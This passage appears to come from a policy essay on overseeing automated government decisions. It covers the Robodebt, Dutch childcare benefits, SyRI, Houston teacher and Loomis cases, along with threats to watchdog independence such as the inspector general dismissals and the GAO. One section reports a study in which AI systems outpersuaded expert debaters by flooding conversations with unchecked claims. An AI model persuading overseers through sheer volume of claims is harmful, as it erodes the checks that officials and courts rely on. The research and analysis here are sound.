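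Ironically, as Sterz and colleagues also note, governments often buy an AI system because they think it will outperform their staff, and then rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes. The parity argument implies that those staff should nearly always defer to the system.

Green's critique has led to calls for institutions to do more of the oversight, and for evidence that people can do the job before a law relies on them. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but cite cases in which operators did catch automated errors, and they think researchers are learning what helps. In one promising technique, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability, instead of a single answer. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this has made the joint decisions more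 accurate. For benefits, it would direct staff to the doubtful claims, but it would not help with claims for which the system produced a single wrong answer.

Most of this evidence concerns one person checking one output. It is a good reason to doubt an agency that answers every criticism by saying that an official signs off each decision. It is weaker evidence against courts, audit offices and legislatures, which can do things a single caseworker can't. An audit office can have its examiners decide a sample of claims before they see the agency's scores, so that their errors are more independent of the system's. It can measure how often officials override the system and whether they were right to. It can also plant known errors among the cases and see how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with test weapons in luggage. None of these methods requires the examiners to judge every claim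 better than the system does.

### Reasons written to persuade

An overseer who can't work out the answer herself has to rely partly on the executive's reasons, and an agency can have AI write those. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested how persuasive AI writing can be. They ran four experiments that included 18,978 conversations.

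In the first, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

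The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any moment in their old conversations. The AI still kept a lead over them. That lead disappeared when the AI had to write about 50 words at a time, rather than its usual nearly 300, and wait a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters did. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

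Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People's sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

The effect held for actions as well as opinions. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

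Overseers should have some advantages over these participants, who were online volunteers giving opinions, with no duty to get anything right and no opposing advocate to hear. A judge hears both sides, can take weeks and can ask for the documents. But knowing more about the subject seems to have helped participants only a little. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure how well knowledge protects people from persuasion in general, but they give little reason to expect a few more experts on a committee's staff to be enough.

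The effect of the AI conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That may be reassuring for election campaigns, but it matters less for oversight, because a committee may vote the same week and a judgment stays in force even after the judge has forgotten the argument for it.

Since the AI's advantage came from volume, one remedy is to limit the length of official justifications, as many courts already do with written arguments. An agency could respond by cutting the awkward qualifications first, so the limit should apply to the argument and not to the record behind it.

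An overseer can also check claims against the record instead of relying on her sense of whether someone is misleading her. Suppose a justification contains hundreds of factual claims and one in ten is false. If a clerk picks 20 at random and compares each with the record, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The clerk needs patience and access to the record, but often no more expertise than it takes to follow a reference. This check won't catch a justification that misleads by leaving things out.

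Someone with a reason to look for the omissions, such as the claimant's lawyer or the opposition's staff, might catch them. They would need the same record as the agency and probably AI of similar quality, or they would be in the debaters' position. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that unequal access to AI could let the better-equipped side win with a weaker case. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models could tilt a dispute by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

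## How oversight of automated government decisions has failed and succeeded

Governments have already automated decisions about benefits, jobs and prison sentences. Five well-documented cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States show how courts, ombudsmen and parliaments respond when a system goes wrong. In two of them, overseers let an unlawful practice harm people for years. In another two, courts acted against systems they couldn't fully inspect. In the last, a court let judges keep seeing a secret risk score as long as it came with warnings. Only one of the five systems is known to have used machine learning. Three used arithmetic or ordinary statistics, and the government never revealed what the other one used.

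### A division sum in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, involved no AI. People on income support reported their earnings each fortnight, because the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the Department of Human Services took people's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year or the period of employment, and compared this average with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Anyone who didn't reply, or whose explanation the department rejected, got a debt and often a 10% penalty.

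Suppose a student claimed benefits for the first 13 fortnights of a year and truthfully reported no earnings, then stopped claiming and earned A$26,000 over the remaining 13. The department would average her income over all 26 fortnights, get A$1,000 a fortnight, and infer that she had hidden A$13,000 while claiming, a mistake anyone can see without understanding computers.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. That year Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. Both facts appear in a summary of the 2023 Royal Commission report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to Self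 Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed they owed money.

Even the cabinet didn't know what it had approved. When Social Services objected in early 2015, officials at Human Services removed the references to averaging, and ministers received a version stating that the department's way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how little chance ministers had to notice. The scheme was part of one of 51 social services proposals before a committee that met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mostly from summaries. The Royal Commission had blamed the minister, Scott Morrison, for failing to make an obvious inquiry. The anti-corruption commission disagreed on the grounds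 that he was entitled to rely on his department's assurance that the scheme needed no new law.

### 431 unpublished rulings

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 tribunal members questioned income averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted it in about 114 others. The department therefore lost the point in roughly four out of five of these cases. But the hearings were private, the department didn't attend, and the tribunal didn't publish the results.

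Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. Before deciding, he had asked the department specific legal questions, and its reply did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times.

The department accepted these defeats and kept averaging. Its lawyers found no legal error to appeal against, and a May 2018 recommendation gave a further reason not to appeal: a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The department also didn't mention the rulings to tribunal members hearing other cases. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (fewer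 than three per person per month).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a better chance of stopping the whole scheme. The office opened an investigation in January 2017 after many complaints, and asked for documents, including legal advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the department withheld some of them. Social Services did hand over the 2014 legal advice, but with newer, favourable advice and a false explanation that the scheme had changed in between. It withheld the instructions given to the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice, and those instructions would have shown that the explanation was false.

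The Ombudsman's staff still had doubts. The question of legality appeared in a draft of their report but not in the final version, which found that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The government then used the report to defend the scheme. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, later said he should have referred the department to the tribunal, according to The New Daily. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted by The Canberra Times.

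In 2017 a Senate committee with a minority of government members recommended suspending the scheme, but the government didn't need the Senate's permission to keep running it. A later inquiry pressed for legal advice that ministers refused to release. Its final report, the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), has a section on the deliberate withholding of information.

The scheme collapsed when claimants took it to the Federal Court. Legal aid lawyers brought a test case for one woman in early 2019, but the department dropped her debt before a judge could rule. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government consented in a second case to a declaration that averaged income could not establish Deanna Amato's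 debt (barnoldlaw, 2021).

Many tribunal members understood social security law better than the officials who designed the scheme, so a lack of expertise among the overseers doesn't explain this delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission lists the "profound ignorance" of that law in the branch that designed the scheme among the main factors behind one official's corrupt conduct. Tribunal members could cancel the debt in front of them, but they couldn't make the department apply the same reasoning to everyone else.

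### What Australia changed

A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, it can compel a department to attend, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The same reform revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that could have looked into the pattern of rulings. The council had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the new rules would have led the tribunal to act by March 2017, but he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling. The council's current review includes the department's absence from first hearings, according to an issues paper from the Attorney-General's Department.

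The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions and letting independent experts see the business rules behind them. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

Her statement responded to the anti-corruption commission's findings that month. The commission found that one former official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled Social Services and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial. All the investigations that followed the Royal Commission are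 now finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). In a separate class action, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, but much of the harm came from officials applying a harsh rule. The state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles up later. Parents must pay a share themselves, and if they couldn't document all of it, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, a parent who received €10,000 and could document only €1,000 of her €1,500 share would have had to return the full €10,000. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority also judged that many of them had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

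From 2013, a risk-classification model helped the Dutch tax authority choose which applicants for childcare benefits to check. It learned from past applications, scored new ones and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. For part of the time it was in use, one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data. Special teams also pursued whole childminding agencies and their customers on suspicion of fraud, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused.

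For years the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, supported the tax authority, reading the law as requiring officials to reclaim everything. It overruled some lower-court judges who tried a milder reading. In October 2019 the court reversed its position, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law, and held that the authority could reclaim an amount in proportion to what the parent had failed to pay. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

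More technical expertise would probably not have changed those rulings. The central question was how to interpret a Dutch statute, and these judges were at least as qualified to answer it as the tax authority. They were independent and could annul the authority's decisions. The authority left relevant documents out of some court files, but the judges could see from the amounts involved how harsh the rule was.

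Other overseers noticed the problem earlier but had less power. In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency, and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, had given her superiors similar advice that March, but they didn't follow it. Two members of parliament kept asking questions while ministers gave incomplete answers. One of these members, Pieter Omtzigt, belonged to a governing party, so belonging to the majority doesn't always stop members from challenging ministers.

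The first parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament, which had passed the harsh law and demanded tougher action against fraud. The government resigned a month later, two months before a scheduled election. In February 2024 a second inquiry also found that all three branches had failed, and warned that something similar could happen again. Officials had estimated in 2020 that the affair involved about 26,000 parents. By 2025 the state had recognised about 40,000 as victims and was still processing compensation.

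### SyRI

A district court in The Hague was much stricter with another Dutch anti-fraud system. SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, let public bodies combine data on tax, benefits, housing, debt and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups sued with the support of a trade union. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it thought people would use them to avoid detection. The judges couldn't establish whether SyRI was AI. The claimants argued it involved deep learning and data mining, while the state described a simpler comparison of files.

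On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A government that intrudes on private life must have good reason and provide adequate safeguards. But people flagged by SyRI might never find out, and outsiders couldn't check whether the system discriminated. The risk of discrimination was more serious because the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas. The lack of any way to check the model for faults was enough to make the safeguards inadequate, so the judges did not have to find an actual fault.

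The claimants benefited because Dutch judges can refuse to apply an Act of Parliament that conflicts with a treaty, although they may not test one against the national constitution. The government also had relatively little at stake, since SyRI had covered only a few districts, and it did not appeal. The court had objected to the safeguards in one law, so parliament could still pass another with different safeguards. It did so in 2024, allowing several partnerships of public bodies to combine and analyse data. The new law, which critics call "Super SyRI", came into force in 2025.

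### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district rated many of its teachers using EVAAS, software from the company SAS. It compared pupils' test results with a statistical prediction and attributed the difference to the teacher. A low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job. SAS kept its calculations secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. Seven teachers and their union went to court.

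In May 2017 federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' main constitutional claim to go to trial. A public employer must generally give staff with a protected job a fair chance to contest a dismissal. Neither the teachers nor their expert could reproduce a score, so they couldn't tell whether a data error had lowered it. The district admitted that correcting one score would require rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. Smith didn't think SAS had to give up its trade secrets. In his view, if a secret method made a fair challenge impossible, the district should stop using it for such decisions.

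The judge rejected another claim, that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for judging teachers. The district easily met that standard, because a policy can be rational in law and still work badly. Unlike the claim on which the teachers made progress, this one required the judge to assess the model's accuracy. Having the district's expertise wouldn't have helped him, since only SAS knew how the scores worked.

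The case never reached trial. The district had already let its contract for EVAAS lapse, and in October 2017 it agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the dispute over test scores has resumed in Houston since the state took over the district in 2023. The state-appointed managers again use pupils' results as one part of teacher evaluations.

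Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a case with reasoning similar to Smith's. In West Virginia, Medicaid support for a woman with severe developmental disabilities fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor adopted a secret algorithm. A federal court found that the contractor had provided no "ascertainable standards" and no individual explanation. This court, too, ruled for the claimant without deciding how much support she needed.

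### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had considered a similar trade secret a year before Smith and let the state keep using it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a shooting in which he denied taking part. The state's corrections department gave the sentencing judge a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that uses criminal records and a questionnaire to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The judge mentioned that Loomis had scored as high risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Judges decide sentences, but the score came from the executive, so the appeal was partly about how far judges may rely on the executive's tools.

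In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score, and because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court said judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may wrongly rate more minority offenders as high risk.

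Supporters of the ruling can reply that a sentencing judge hears plenty of other evidence and may otherwise rely on a hunch. The warnings at least give the judge a reason to be careful. But a judge who doesn't know how often the score is wrong, or for whom, can't work out how much to discount it. It is also unclear how a judge can consider a score without letting it affect the sentence. The modest average effects that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found make the ruling less alarming, but they don't show what happened in Loomis's case.

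Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a court needing more technical knowledge. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that her colleagues' limited understanding of COMPAS had been a problem. The court had turned down the company's request to submit a brief and did not appoint its own expert. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling still governs the use of these scores in Wisconsin.

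### Comparing the cases

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | SyRI | Houston | *Loomis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Simple automation | Machine-learning risk score and human investigations | Undisclosed | Statistical model | Statistical model |
| People affected | About 381,000 received refunds | About 40,000 recognised parents | Residents of a few districts | Teachers in one district | One defendant; the rule covers others in Wisconsin |
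| Independence | Mostly present | Present in the courts | Present | Present | Present |
| Expertise | Enough to see the error | Enough on the law, little on the model | Little on the system | Little on the system | Little on the system |
| Access | Officials withheld documents | Incomplete | Refused, which counted against the state | Refused, which counted against the district | Refused, but the court accepted the score |
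| Time | Years too late | Years too late | Before wider use | Too late for some teachers | Before the sentence ended |
| Power to remedy | One case at a time, until 2019 | Strong in the highest court | Strong | Enough to force a settlement | Strong |
| Will | Strong in some tribunal members, weak in the Ombudsman's office | Weak in the highest court until 2019 | Strong | Strong | Disputed |

The failures and successes differ most clearly in how overseers responded when the government did not provide information. The Australian Ombudsman had doubts but published a favourable report. The judges in The Hague and Houston treated the missing information as a reason to rule against the government, which they could do because the law required the government to provide safeguards or a fair hearing. The court in *Loomis* faced a similar lack of information and a similar legal argument, but it was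 satisfied with less. The results therefore depended on legal grounds and a judge's willingness to use them, as well as on access to information.

These cases count against the strongest form of the parity claim, that an overseer can never do its job without matching the executive's expertise, and Houston alone is enough to refute it. The Dutch benefits cases suggest that an overseer can have enough expertise on the central question and still fail. Both results fit the calculation in which a reviewer needs parity to replace the executive's answer with her own, but not to insist on an explanation or an inquiry.

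A defender of parity could reply that the courts in Houston and The Hague avoided the hard question of whether the systems worked, and that either court could have stopped something useful. Expertise would also have helped in the Netherlands, where a technical auditor with access to the risk model might have found the citizenship input years before the data protection authority ruled on it. Robodebt is a poor guide here because its error was easy to understand. If the fault had been in a large neural network with hundreds of inputs, tribunal members might not have noticed a pattern.

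Five famous cases can't show how often oversight works or which condition matters most. We know about the two failures because somebody eventually exposed them, so a scoring system that is still harming people unnoticed can't appear in the table. The cases also don't include a useful system that a court wrongly stopped. Three of the five are mainly about courts, and in each of those the claimants had good lawyers. The judgements about whether overseers were willing to act are especially uncertain, because knowing that an overseer failed makes it easy to assume it was unwilling.

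A better test would start with systems chosen at random from a government's full list, before anyone knew which were faulty. An audit office could measure the systems' errors and then check which errors courts, ombudsmen or legislators had already found. However, few governments have a complete list.

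## What keeps overseers independent: appointments, dismissal, money and party

Terry Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt in March 2017, left the tribunal later that year because the government did not renew his appointment. Nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason. But his colleagues depended on the same government for their renewals, and they could have concluded that ruling against it would put their jobs at risk. An executive that controls reappointments can weaken an overseer in this way without changing its legal powers.

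### The levers and the safeguards

Whoever appoints a watchdog can choose a friend or leave an acting head in charge. An acting head may want the permanent job and so avoid offending the appointer. Britain had only an interim Parliamentary Ombudsman for more than a year from March 2024. Legislatures can guard against such appointments by drawing up the shortlist themselves or requiring the opposition's agreement.

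Dismissal is the most direct way for a government to control a watchdog. The law can restrict it to listed causes such as neglect of duty, require notice and written reasons, or leave the decision to the legislature. A long, non-renewable term solves the problem that Carney's colleagues faced, because a watchdog can't win a second term by pleasing the government.

Cutting an overseer's budget works more slowly. A government that controls the budget can leave a watchdog with all its powers but too few staff to use them. Controlling its hiring has a similar effect. A government that controls publication can also withhold a report or delay it until after an election.

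The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions, to which most national audit offices belong, set out eight principles of independence in its Mexico Declaration of 2007. They include secure tenure for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, and freedom to decide what to publish and when. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it is a useful benchmark.

| | US inspector general (large departments) | GAO | Audit office under the Mexico Declaration | UK Parliamentary Ombudsman |
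|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | President, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends names | A process independent of the executive | The Crown, in practice with the House of Commons' approval |
| Who can dismiss | President, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for listed causes | A process independent of the executive | The Crown, at the request of both Houses of Parliament |
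| Term | None | 15 years, non-renewable | Fixed and long enough to remove fear of retaliation | Up to seven years, non-renewable |
| Budget | Congress, starting from the president's request | Congress | Free of executive control, with a right of appeal to the legislature | Parliament, after negotiation with the Treasury |
| Staff | Inspector general hires | Comptroller general, its head, hires | Office manages its own | Ombudsman hires, but the Treasury approves numbers |
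| Publication | Reports to the department's head and Congress, and publishes most reports | Reports to Congress and publishes most reports | Office decides content and timing | Reports to Parliament |

An executive needs only one weak point to undermine an overseer's independence. That weak point is dismissal for an inspector general, appointment for the GAO, and probably funding for the British ombudsman.

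### Seventeen dismissals

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, and only two cabinet departments kept theirs. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each of those dismissed received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

Congress had tried to make this harder. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress changed the law in 2022 because Trump had dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying only that he had lost confidence in them. The law now requires a president to give 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted by Law & Crime), but Trump gave neither.

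Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. She found that they had not shown irreparable harm, because Trump could have reinstated them, sent Congress his reasons and dismissed them again 30 days later. Reyes then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows both sides preparing in July 2026 to seek a final judgment. The 2022 rule requires a president to give Congress reasons before dismissing an inspector general, but ignoring it has so far had few consequences for Trump.

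The administration argues that the Constitution lets a president remove such officers as he sees fit. Reyes did not reject that argument. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as reasoning that the watchdogs would lose "even if" the notice rule was constitutional. Florida, Tennessee and a former inspector general, Eric Soskin, filed briefs supporting the government. A practical argument for the removal power is that a president gets blamed for waste in the departments and may want people he trusts looking for it.

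One of the eight was Michael Missal of Veterans Affairs, the department with nearly half of the reported high-impact AI uses. Inspectors general have kept auditing AI since the dismissals. In 2026 the inspectors general for the tax agency and the Small Business Administration both criticised gaps in their agencies' records, although Trump had dismissed the latter's previous inspector general. But missing records do little to embarrass the White House. Reporting that an agency's AI was singling out the president's critics would take more courage, and anyone in the job now knows that Trump dismissed the last group.

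The people under an inspector general have more protection, at least for now. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, citing the president's constitutional powers. The law allows the government to dismiss such officials only for reasons that "promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that she had been entitled to those protections. He said that *Slaughter* did not apply to "inferior officers", who work under more senior ones, according to ABC News' *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*. The department will appeal. If higher courts accept Furman's reasoning, it should help protect the analyst who tests an agency's model and the official who hands over its logs, even when the president can dismiss their boss.

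### A board without a quorum

A president can also disable a multi-member watchdog by removing enough of its members. The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones, and in 2024 it held a public forum on their use of AI. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum, so the board could no longer start new reviews.

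Two of the three sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order in July. The statute gives members six-year terms but doesn't restrict the president's power to remove them, so the judge had to infer a restriction from the board's purpose. *Slaughter* makes that inference harder to defend. The members could still argue that a board which only reviews and advises has no executive power, a possibility the Supreme Court left open.

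### The GAO's budget and its empty chair

A president can't dismiss the comptroller general, who leads the GAO. But in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to the office's budget, or $396.5 million. Duffany (2025), writing for an advocacy group that opposed the cut, reports in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* that it put about 2,200 jobs at risk. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chair, said it would curtail "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats thought it was revenge for the GAO's findings that the White House had unlawfully withheld money. Congress did not adopt the cut. The law it passed that November gave the GAO about $812 million for 2026, roughly the same as the year before.

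The threat came from Congress, the branch the GAO serves. The Mexico Declaration's guidance on money is mainly about keeping it out of the executive's control, which doesn't help much when the legislature's majority shares the executive's complaints. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, has complained that the GAO is "hyper partisan" and bases its legal assessments on which party holds the White House, according to RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026).

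Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and an acting head, Orice Williams Brown, has run the Government Accountability Office (GAO) since. A 1980 law requires a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes past selections. In 1981 the commission met and agreed on eight names. In the 1990s and in 2010 the parties couldn't agree and sent the president separate lists, but only after months of interviews. President Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and his own.

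In 2026 the commission never met. On a Wednesday afternoon in November, Republican staff of the Senate committee responsible for the nomination asked some Democratic offices for names by 8 a.m. the next day. The commission's six Republicans sent three names, and on 16 November Trump nominated one of them, Eric Ueland.

The law does not explicitly require the parties to agree, as the conservative outlet RedState points out, and they had sent separate lists before, as Rand Paul, the committee's chair, noted. But skipping the meetings and interviews was new. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that James Lankford, a Republican senator, thought the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but wasn't sure it had followed the spirit.

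Ueland is one of Vought's deputies at the budget office. The GAO has found that this office broke the Impoundment Control Act 12 times under Trump. The act restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026), Ueland told senators that he had deliberately not read the GAO's findings, to avoid prejudging them. He promised to resist interference and to take advice on when to step aside.

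In April Ueland hinted that AI could review executive orders and budget office memos to keep federal management "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent", according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. This is a modest version of the presidential model that Rozenshtein fears. As comptroller general, Ueland would lead the office best placed to audit such a system. His experience could make him a better auditor, because he would know where to look. But senators would have trouble relying on a favourable audit from someone who had promoted the idea.

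FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes a letter in which 540 former GAO employees made the same point about all of the office's work. They warned that if one party sees the leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss".

The committee approved Ueland by eight votes to seven on 1 December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept the nomination out of a group vote on the Senate floor (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). The next day Tillis said he would keep blocking it and that he objected to the process, not to Ueland (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026).

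If the Senate does confirm Ueland, a later Congress could try to remove him. Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) that Democrats could do so in 2029 if they held both chambers and the presidency. They would need the presidency because removal takes a joint resolution, which the president normally has to sign. The listed causes for removal include "inefficiency", which a determined majority could interpret broadly. Some Democrats would see removal as fair revenge, but it would also teach the next comptroller general to pay attention to which party wins elections.

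### Does *Slaughter* reach bodies that answer to Congress?

*Slaughter* gives the president control over people who exercise executive power, which the GAO mostly doesn't do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court treated the comptroller general as an officer of Congress because Congress can remove him, so it ruled that he could not decide which budget cuts the executive had to make. Together, the two cases probably leave the GAO independent of the president as long as it only investigates, audits and reports. That would include testing an agency's AI system and publishing the results.

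Vought has described the GAO as "a quasi-legislative independent entity". The Supreme Court used the same term for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that *Slaughter* overruled. If the GAO were the same kind of agency as the FTC, the president might be able to dismiss its head, the comptroller general. *Bowsher* is a strong argument against this, because the Court treated the comptroller general as answerable to Congress.

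The GAO's power to sue is more open to legal challenge. The Impoundment Control Act lets the comptroller general sue to make the executive release withheld money. In *Slaughter*, the majority classed suing companies for penalties as executive power, so the administration could argue that only someone the president can dismiss may enforce a spending law. The GAO could reply that it would be defending Congress's power over money, not punishing a private company. If the administration won, possibly nobody could enforce the Act. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?* cites Politico's reporting that the Supreme Court indicated in autumn 2025 that only the GAO can sue under it.

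Inspectors general work inside the executive, so the ruling applies to them more easily. The notice rule might survive because it only delays a dismissal. Inspectors general may also count as inferior officers because they work under a department head's general supervision. If so, Furman's reasoning would help them.

### Party loyalty and the will to act

By mid-November 2026 the GAO had not sued over any of the unlawful withholding it had found, although members of both parties were urging it to. Its lawyers had the expertise to reach their findings and the independence to publish them, but the findings alone did not compel the government to release the money. The GAO may not have sued because an acting head was reluctant to start a constitutional fight, or because its lawyers feared losing.

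The conditions depend on one another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an audit office can detect 80% of seriously faulty AI systems, its nervous leadership publishes half of what it finds, and the legislature acts on a quarter of what is published. The share of faulty systems that get corrected is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. Hiring perfect auditors would raise this to only 12.5%, while getting the legislature to act on half the reports, or the leadership to publish everything, would raise it to 20%. The stages also affect one another, because clearer evidence can embarrass a legislature into acting. But if the leadership publishes nothing or the legislature never acts, no faulty systems are corrected, however good the auditors are.

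In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes explain why politicians often lack the will to check another branch. James Madison expected them to defend the powers of their own branch, but parties soon gave them a competing loyalty. A member of Congress usually gains more when a president of her own party succeeds than when Congress wins a dispute with him. Levinson and Pildes therefore expect the branches to check each other when different parties control them, and much less when one party controls both.

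Studies of congressional investigations partly support this. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that high-profile investigations from 1946 to 1990 were about as common when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016) measured days of hearings over a much longer period and found that divided government led to considerably more investigation in the House, with much less effect in the Senate. The parties were also less unified in the decades Mayhew studied, so his result may be a poor guide to Congress now.

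The dispute over Ueland shows that party loyalty has limits. Republican senator Lisa Murkowski said she had no problem with him personally but objected that Congress had "chosen to look the other way on our own law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*. Susan Collins, another Republican, was troubled by his connection to Vought because only the GAO can sue over withheld money. They were defending Congress as an institution, as Madison hoped members would. But Collins and Tillis are leaving the Senate, and the party has less influence over members who won't face its voters again.

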